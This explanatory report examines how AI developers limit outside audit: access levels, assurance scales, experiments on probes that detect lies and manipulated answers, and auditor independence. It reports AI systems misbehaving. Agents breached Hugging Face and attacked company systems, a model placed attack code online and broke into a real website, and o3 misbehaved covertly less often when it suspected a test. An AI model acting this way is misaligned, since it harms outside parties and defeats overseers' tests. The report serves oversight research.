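# How closed ecosystems of AI developers and agents resist outside audit and correction

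## How outside correction works and where it can be blocked

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems and hold most of the information about how those systems behave. Their own staff train the models, run most of the tests and decide when to release them. Outsiders still find faults, and the companies sometimes fix them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before release that developers then addressed. Such a change is an outside correction, meaning a change to a system or practice brought about by someone who does not answer to its owner.

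Outside correction is hardest in a closed ecosystem. This is a company, community, platform or group of AI agents whose members or rules determine what outsiders can learn about it and change in it. Ecosystems can be closed to different degrees and in three main ways.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to its internal systems. It also listed the employees whom assessors may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

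A vendor platform is the service through which a company sells its model. A hospital that builds a triage tool on one can send queries and read answers, but the vendor sets the rules for testing and can change the model at any time.

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. An agent population is a group of AI agents that can read and react to one another's output, and several hundred coding agents sharing notes on one job would be an example. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, which made such groups a public concern.

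### Evaluation, verification and audit

People who call for outside scrutiny of AI often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six technology companies signed a White House document in September 2026 promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could arguably keep that promise with a week of tests on a finished model, but that would not be an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the word.

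They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. Most people in the field use "evaluation" more narrowly, to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and this sense is more useful for distinguishing evaluation from an audit. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

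Suppose a developer says that its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. An evaluator sends the chatbot several thousand such requests and counts the refusals. Verification means checking that customers get the version that was tested, with the same filter running, because even a flawless evaluation could miss that the filter was off for some customers. An auditor does both kinds of check, then reads the incident logs, interviews the staff who can switch the filter off, and checks whether they follow the company's written policy.

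Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, with both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It applies to developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. In January 2026 they wrote that nothing yet fully met this definition, although they placed a few early reviews on the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit can support. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and might carry out such audits, which is a reason to scrutinise their recommendations more than their definitions.

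### The five stages

An audit, a customer's complaint or a journalist's story can bring about a correction. Whatever the route, five things have to happen.

1. **Someone sees a flaw.** This takes contact with the system or with the people who run it. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), which draws on interviews with auditors, describes limited access to information as a fundamental barrier to comprehensive audits.
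2. **Someone establishes it.** A suspicion has to become evidence, which takes repeated trials, data and time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. A voluntary standard among evaluators puts the time that independent work often needs at 20 business days or more, NPR reports.
3. **Someone reports it** to a person or body that can do something about it. Contracts, legal threats and the fear of losing access all discourage this. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, has itself disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies.
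4. **The audience believes it.** An outsider whose evidence sits on the company's servers may have no way to convince a sceptic. Inside a cohesive team there is the added problem of groupthink, in which members keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away.
5. **The owner acts.** It changes the system or withdraws it. Pressure matters here, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) holds that accountability must include sanctions.

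Academic accounts of auditing divide the work differently. *AI auditing* (2024) describes a sequence that starts with "harms discovery" (deciding what to look for and in whom), moves to analyzing performance, and ends with communication and advocacy. This sequence gives more detail about the early work but ends around the time the report is released. The five stages cover more of what happens afterwards, since a correct, public report can still change nothing.

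### The arithmetic of a chain

Write S, E, R, B and A for the events that someone sees the flaw, establishes it, reports it, is believed, and that the owner then acts. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all five happen:

P(correction) = P(S) × P(E | S) × P(R | S, E) × P(B | S, E, R) × P(A | S, E, R, B)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that one stage succeeds given that every earlier stage has succeeded, so the stages need not be independent.

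To use invented numbers, if each of the five chances is 0.8, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so two flaws in three go uncorrected. If one chance drops to 0.1 and the others stay at 0.8, the product falls to about 0.04, whichever stage is the weak one. Improving the weak stage then helps most. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the total, whereas raising one of the strong stages from 0.8 to 1 lifts the total only from 0.04 to 0.05. Better testing tools therefore do little to get flaws corrected at a company that ignores the reports it receives.

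Extra routes to correction help if they are separate, but a block that they all share cancels nearly all of the benefit. Suppose a customer, an academic and a journalist pursue the same flaw independently, each with a 0.33 chance of getting it fixed. The chance that all three fail is 0.67³, or about 0.30, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.70. If all three instead depend on a single decision by the owner, who acts on one established complaint in ten, the chance of a fix cannot exceed 0.10, however many people complain. With the other four stages at 0.8 on each route, it is about 0.08, and it falls to zero if the owner never acts.

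Nobody has measured these chances for a real AI company, and they would be hard to measure because flaws that no one sees leave no record. The factors also affect one another. A researcher who expects the owner to do nothing may not bother to report a flaw, so a low chance at the last stage lowers the chance at the third. The formula still holds, but it would be a mistake to assume that one of the five numbers can change while the others stay fixed.

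### Exit and voice

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert O. Hirschman gave the classic account of how dissatisfied people discipline an organisation. According to Tufts University's summary, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, they have two basic choices: they can leave (exit), or say what should change and try to persuade the others (voice). A customer who switches suppliers and an engineer who resigns both use exit. An engineer who stays and writes a critical memo uses voice.

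Voice and exit affect different stages of correction. People who speak up can explain what is wrong, so voice serves the reporting stage. People who leave deprive the organisation of money or talent, which gives it a motive to act, but managers cannot tell from a departure alone what went wrong. Punishing people who speak up therefore weakens the third stage, reporting, and making it hard to leave weakens the last stage, action. An organisation that does both can carry on with a known fault for a long time.

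Making exit easy is not enough, though, because exit can weaken criticism from within. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school loses the people best able to say where it is failing, and it has little financial reason to win them back. Exit can also strengthen protest, as in East Germany in 1989, when mass departures helped bring people who wanted to stay out into the streets. In a workplace, a loyal employee may keep quiet because a manager may mistake criticism for disloyalty.

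Hirschman was writing about members and customers, but many of the people an AI system can harm are neither. They never bought the system, so they cannot stop buying it, and the company does not have to answer their complaints. This is a large part of the argument for audits, since an auditor can examine a system on behalf of people who have no relationship with its owner.

### What happened in other industries

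Brundage and colleagues compare AI with industries that already rely on outside checks. Milk is the clearest example of several separate checks on one product. Farmers and dairy cooperatives test it raw, processing plants test it again on arrival, and regulators take random samples along the supply chain. Each tester has its own methods and incentives, so one is likely to catch contamination that another misses. The system can still fail. In 2008 a Chinese producer sold baby formula containing melamine, thousands of babies went to hospital, and distrust of Chinese milk lasted at least a decade.

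Two checks can be blocked at the same point, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the plane's parts. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The company and the regulator were formally separate checks, but much of both depended on the same managers, who often overruled the technical experts.

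Financial auditors routinely see their clients' confidential books, which shows that companies can open sensitive records to outsiders. But access did not protect investors in Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. The United States later set up a board to inspect auditors, and the board's inspectors still complain of box-ticking in audits.

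Penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its computer systems, is a more encouraging precedent. The testers act as adversaries, but the client usually wants the results, and the two sides often fix problems together over several rounds. Product testing falls in between. The Underwriters Laboratories safety mark appears on 22 billion products a year, which suggests that firms will pay for outside tests when buyers look for the mark. However, getting every firm to take part has often required legal mandates.

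These selected cases do not measure how much auditing reduces harm. Brundage and colleagues do not present any of these industries as a gold standard. They point out that food safety rests on a century of settled science, whereas a conclusion about an AI system may go out of date within days. They also note that rigorous oversight often arrived only after a disaster. In the United States, approval of medicines before sale became compulsory after a 1937 drug, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people.

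### Confidentiality and insulation

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. Rivals could copy their training methods, thieves could use security details to steal a model, and users expect their conversations to stay private. Some developers also withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, because publishing those details could help someone do it.

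Insulation is any arrangement, intended or not, that makes an outside finding less likely to lead to a correction. Confidentiality limits who may know a detail, and it need not have this effect. If an auditor reads the secret material under a non-disclosure agreement and then publishes a conclusion, the public doesn't see the detail, but the correction can still go ahead. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which directors, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, the public would get a redacted one, and the auditor would attest that the redactions were reasonable. They think legitimate secrecy explains only part of what companies currently leave out.

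An opinion article, Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, distinguishes protecting technical details from protecting a company from embarrassment. The distinction is sensible, but motives are hard to prove, and an arrangement can block correction without a bad motive. For example, a secrecy rule meant to stop industrial spies also binds an engineer who has noticed a fault. It makes more sense to ask which of the five stages an arrangement weakens and whether a finding has another route. A good reason for the arrangement then counts as a benefit to weigh against the harm to correction.

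OpenAI's programme for embedded assessors gives them a list of approved contacts, which makes flaws harder to find because employees are often the ones who know where to look. So does the lack of access to the company's internal Slack messages, which Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticised in comments to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. That is far more than most outside evaluators have had. On balance, the programme probably makes an outsider more likely to see a flaw, though less so than the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in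 September would have.

Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have access on terms agreed with OpenAI, so the company could close all four routes to outside correction by withdrawing its permission. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 and alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", does not depend on that permission.

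## How much access outside auditors get and how much they need

Even auditors whom a developer lets in may see very little. Most outside evaluators have been able to send a model questions and read its answers, but have had to rely on what the company tells them for much of the rest. Evaluators ask for more access and developers resist, and both sides have had little evidence about how much access a particular kind of audit needs.

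### From black-box to white-box access

A language model is a neural network, a series of layers that each turn one set of numbers into another. Its weights are the permanent numbers set by training. Its activations are the temporary numbers that pass between layers while the model handles a prompt. The network then gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, which software converts into a probability. A user sees only the words the software then picks.

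*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs. Without exposing the model's internals, a developer can also offer versions from earlier in training, a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse, the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) and the option to turn off the filters on dangerous requests. These help an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. Someone testing the public product often can't tell, and any danger they find has already reached users.

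The main weakness of black-box testing is coverage. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, an evaluator who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Skilled testers do better than random, but they can still miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, if they don't guess the phrase.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as some activations and the logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token. An evaluator can then calculate the probability of an answer from the logits instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. Fine-tuning shows what the model could do if someone removed its refusals, so it gives a more reliable upper bound on the danger.

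White-box access lets evaluators see all of a model's activations and its gradients, which show how a small change inside the network would alter its output. Evaluators can use the gradients to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, whereas black-box testers have to guess. Evaluators with white-box access can also alter the activations or train a probe, a small model that checks the activations for signs of lying.

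People use these labels inconsistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British security institute RUSI, borrows the three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in the middle one, whereas Charnock and colleagues put it in the lowest. Brundage and colleagues include logits in their most basic kind of audit, though Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. A company's statement that it grants "black-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the evaluator received.

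### Training data, documents, logs and staff

An auditor with complete access to a model still doesn't know how the company uses it. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that help, including details of the training data, which show what dangerous subjects the model was trained on and so what to test. The deployment settings, such as the model's standing instructions and tools, help explain its behavior, and details of the safeguards show where to look for gaps.

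The fourth kind is the company's own test results, which can reveal blind spots or selective reporting of favourable results. The amount of detail companies share can vary widely. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator with the full internal reports could have checked that claim.

Company records and interviews reveal faults that testing a single model cannot. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the best-behaved public system while staff use a riskier version internally. Records of computing use can expose an undisclosed training run. Minutes and incident reports show who knew about a problem, and interviews show whether people follow the written procedure. An auditor who looks only at the public service may also miss weak security around the model's weights,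 which a thief could run without the company's filters.

Charnock and colleagues point out that extra documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to use them. They report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet the EU AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

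### Two scales: access and assurance

The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice. It names three standards that could count as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

- **AL1** matches "best practice". It consists of enriched black-box access, the system prompt, outlines of the training data and safeguards, and at least 20 business days. They suggest it for minor updates and for models that pose low systemic risk.
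- **AL2** matches "the state of the art". It adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the software picks words, the safety filters' responses and a detailed account of the company's own testing methods. It suits a release with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** matches "more innovative" methods. It adds full activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

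On this reading, an evaluation shorter than a week does not meet even AL1. The reading is the researchers' own, and they acknowledge that the Code allows others. They think AL2 is clearly within reach of the leading companies but consider AL3 more speculative, because in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues measure how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion about a company.

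| Level | Length and typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
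| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, constant monitoring, any member of staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
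| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. They recommend that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced companies soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

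A high score on one scale does not guarantee a high score on the other. An evaluator could spend five weeks with full access to one model's internals, which is AL3 for model access, and still learn almost nothing about the company's other systems or how its managers decide on a release. The evaluator's report would then give only limited assurance about the company.

### What internals can reveal

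Some direct evidence that deep access matters comes from an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask other people to find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but a team that could only send prompts through the API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The advantage looks smaller in another comparison the paper cites, where white-box detectors of deception only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

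A newer argument for deep access is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports results from Apollo's work with OpenAI on the reasoning model o3. When the researchers deleted passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test the model recognises can therefore make it look safer than it is.

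Reading the chain of thought catches some cases in which a model suspects it is being tested, but the model may not write the suspicion down. Anthropic used probes and other tools to look inside its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness it put into words. That comparison required access to the model's activations, which Anthropic had as its developer.

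Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. The o3 experiment also supports asking for less than full white-box access, because the researchers edited the model's reasoning text, not its activations. The Mythos result is better evidence for giving auditors access to activations.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how much access an audit needs and whether anything else can replace it. Their framework varies how far into the target model an auditor can see, how many queries they can make, and how much computing power they have. The researchers measure how well the audit works at each combination.

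The auditor in their experiments is a probe, h. It uses the available information, S, to estimate a fact, ψ, such as the size of a model's bias. Training on examples with known answers brings the estimate, h(S), close to ψ. Deeper access adds information to S. P(r) is the best score that any of the researchers' probe designs achieves with a given combination of resources, r.

They then draw level curves, which join combinations with the same P(r), as contour lines on a map join points of equal height. These curves give the "exchange rate" between resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor with 50 queries and a view of the internals does as well as one with 80 queries and outputs alone. At that point, 30 extra queries make up for the missing internals. The rate can change along the curve, and sometimes adding one resource does nothing to replace another.

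**The fairness gap.** In this task the auditor estimates how differently a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two classes, treats two groups on average:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the prediction for a person x, A marks the person's group and E is the average. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries. Larger probes cut the average error of the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

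This makes sense because the gap is in the model's outputs, and an auditor who can already see outputs mostly needs more of them. In the simplest estimate, the random error in a difference between two averages shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so the error with 100 queries is a fifth of the error with 4.

**Manipulated answers.** A dishonest developer can answer a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender, for example, might answer a question about a rejected applicant with the model's output for a similar applicant who was accepted. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers. To make the swaps hard to spot, they picked substitute inputs that were close to the original and received the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random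 honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

A probe given only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over the different budgets, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer (the one nearest the output) raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer, which is nearest the input and plausibly retains more information about it, added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but making probes larger than the smallest sizes rarely helped.

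So an auditor who sees only predictions could not detect the cheating even with more queries or computing power. However, the simulated cheat handed over genuine activations, computed on the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue that forging many layers of activations is harder than flipping an answer, which is plausible, but they did not test a developer who tries to forge them.

The third task, on lies, uses real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, which labels replies as honest or lies. In the training examples, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not those instructions.

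On average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so thirty times the data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. From the reply text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, however, more data could make up for missing layers.

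The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new ones. When models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47), and more access worsened detection. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably a better estimate of performance in practice than 0.99.

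These results don't give regulators a fixed trade-off between access and compute to write into a rule. The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny, with five inputs each. A cleverer method might do better with the same resources, so P(r) is a lower bound. Training the probes also took labelled examples, which a real auditor may not have. "Compute" in the study means only the size of the probe, and tests of what a model can do may need far more computing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (chunks of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

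Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", but this conflicts with the idea of an exchange rate less than it seems to. They have in mind faults such as backdoors, and the manipulation task supports their conclusion, since no tested number of queries helped an auditor who saw only predictions. They also accept that deeper access can partly offset a short evaluation. A developer could reasonably offer more queries instead of access to the internals for a fairness audit, but an auditor testing for deception needs the internals most.

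### The developers' case and the replies

Developers' first worry is copying. An outsider who sees a model's log-probabilities may be able to infer details of its size and architecture, and someone with gradients may recover more. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary API access can let people extract training data or use a model's answers to train a rival. This supports the developers' fears, but refusing auditors does not remove the risks of API access, since paying customers have it too.

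Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of security risk from outside evaluation: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, discovery of ways around its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and persistent access. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and their severity ratings are expert judgements. Google supported the project. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how between them, even unintentionally.

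Training sets and logs can contain private information about people who never agreed to let an auditor read it, and privacy law limits access to some datasets. Export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain technical details. Deep access also takes staff time and can delay a release.

The usual reply is that an auditor can examine something without taking it away. In mergers, companies put confidential records in "clean rooms", isolated spaces where an approved team can study them. Brundage and colleagues propose similar environments for AI audits, or having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. They add that the company should not be able to watch or influence the tests, because it could then tune its models to pass them. Charnock and colleagues favour interfaces that let evaluators run white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

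Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could in principle let an evaluator test a model while the developer keeps the model secret and the evaluator keeps the test questions secret. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit, but only on small systems outside production, and it isn't yet a practical way to audit a leading model.

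Developers can also grant access in stages. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only what a task requires, for a limited time, with controls that match the risk. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. For example, if staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outsiders should get a version of the model with the same control. The company would have to justify withholding a tool, which seems right because it has already decided that its own testers needed it.

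If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do best to refuse.

### What evaluators receive in late 2026

OpenAI publishes more detail than most developers about the terms on which it gives evaluators access. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that evaluators by default get models intended for public release, with deeper access where an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, evaluators received early versions of the model, selected internal results and models with fewer safeguards, and several organisations could read the chain of thought. This access covers much of AL1. In May 2026 OpenAI added that it was giving evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from a model,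 and confirmed that METR and Apollo Research had used reasoning traces in evaluations of its models since GPT-5.

Two accidents in July 2026 complicated the case for looser testing conditions. The UK AI Security Institute had turned off the filters on cyberattacks and allowed internet access so that its tests would resemble a real attack. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol then registered accounts with outside services and placed attack code on a server it had opened to the public internet. In a separate test by Irregular, a security firm, a configuration error connected the model to the internet. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that website.

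Neither accident involved a leak of weights or trade secrets. Both came from poor containment, so they are a stronger reason to improve test environments than to restrict access to model internals.

On 4 August OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing, but it did not yet set new rules. It said the review would examine how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. Stricter rules could prevent another accident, but they could also make tests less realistic. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach that month could not query the main model involved.

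OpenAI's embedded assessors can see some things beyond AL2, such as training data, but only four organisations have that access. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, a fifth of the time the EU Code treats as appropriate.

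## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

An auditor with extensive access to a model may still tell the public very little. In most AI audits, the company being audited also chooses the auditor, agrees on which questions are in scope, and reads the report before anyone else. Sometimes it also pays the auditor. Each of these powers has an ordinary business reason, but they also let the company influence the findings without telling the auditor what to write.

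### From selection to publication

Developers normally choose who examines them. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator (OpenAI's term is "embedded assessor") was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership that began in December 2025. Nobody has shown that this makes Faculty lenient, but a harsh report would put the partnership at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

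The choice of auditor can bias an audit even when every candidate is honest, because evaluators specialise. For example, a company worried about how its agents behave during training could hire a firm that is excellent at testing finished chatbots, and the firm's report would be truthful but wouldn't cover training.

Payment is the more familiar problem, and Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron are the standard example. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR can afford this because it has other funding, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Groups without such backing need another way to pay their staff. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the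 spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay evaluators and argues that they need a viable business model.

The company and the auditor then agree on the scope, and this may be the stage where the company can influence the audit most with the least visible effort. Readers can check whether a report answers its questions, but they rarely know which questions the company turned down. For example, limiting the scope to the public chatbot guarantees the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues describe.

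Once an audit starts, the company decides which records to hand over and who may be present. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams to prevent leaks of trade secrets. An observer could well prevent a leak, but an engineer might also say less about a manager's decision with a colleague listening.

Companies have a good reason to see an auditor's draft, since they can catch factual errors that an outsider would miss. It becomes a problem when they have editorial control, the power to approve, change or remove what an auditor publishes. METR (2026) disclosed in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Lawyers might need to check a text for confidential details, but it is harder to see why a communications department,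 whose job includes managing the company's reputation, should approve an outside safety evaluation.

These terms vary between engagements, even for the same evaluator. A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under agreements that gave the participating companies no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on previous arrangements but added that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

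A right to redact is narrower than a right to approve, but the difference can be hard to draw in practice. Details of how a developer trained a model may explain why the model cheats, but rivals may also want them. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. How much a redaction weakens an audit depends largely on whether the auditor can tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters.

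A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from including confidential information in their reports unless the AI company agrees. Delays also matter, because a finding about a model is much less useful if it comes out after the release it might have changed.

### Access dependence

An evaluator that gets through all of these steps will probably want to come back for the next model. Access dependence means that an auditor needs the audited party's goodwill to be let in again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

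A small model shows how this can suppress a finding without any threat or bad faith. Let R be the reputation an auditor gains by publishing an adverse finding, V the value to it of future access, and q the added chance that publishing will cost it that access. The expected loss is then q × V, and the auditor publishes if

R ≥ qV

If R = 2 and V = 10, in arbitrary units, the break-even point is q = R/V = 0.2. When q is 0.3, the expected loss is 3, which is more than the gain of 2, so the auditor stays silent. When q is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.5, so the auditor publishes. The auditor may stay silent even if the company says nothing, because only the auditor's own estimate of q matters.

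An auditor can also publish a softer version of the same finding. Suppose the softer version earns R = 1.5 and has q = 0.1. Its expected net gain is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, compared with 2 − 3 = −1 for the blunt version and zero for saying nothing, so the auditor publishes the softer version. Softening is likely to be more common than outright suppression, and readers will find it harder to notice because a report still appears and everything in it may be true.

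In this model, a ban on fees reduces what the auditor expects to lose by publishing a finding. If the auditor earns a fee worth F that it would lose along with its access, the condition for publishing becomes R ≥ q(V + F). With q = 0.15 and no fee, the expected loss is 1.5 and the auditor publishes. A fee worth 5 raises the expected loss to 2.25, which is enough to make the auditor suppress the finding. Refusing payment does not reduce V, however, which may be large for an organisation whose main work is studying unreleased models.

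An auditor that works with many developers depends less on any one of them. If it has five equally valuable clients and one cuts it off, it loses a fifth of its access, so V falls from 10 to 2 and it publishes the finding even at q = 0.3. This assumes the other four don't react. According to Reuters, the companies discussed a measure that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

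V can include the public benefit of the flaws the auditor would find on later visits, so even a conscientious auditor may soften one report for the sake of the next five. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the later reports are any blunter.

Nobody has measured q for an AI company, and it could be negative for some findings. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims needs evaluators with a reputation for candour, and evaluators can earn that reputation by publishing critical reports.

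### The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented example is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company's systems. Most of what follows comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' own account of their terms, which discloses more about how they worked than most evaluators have.

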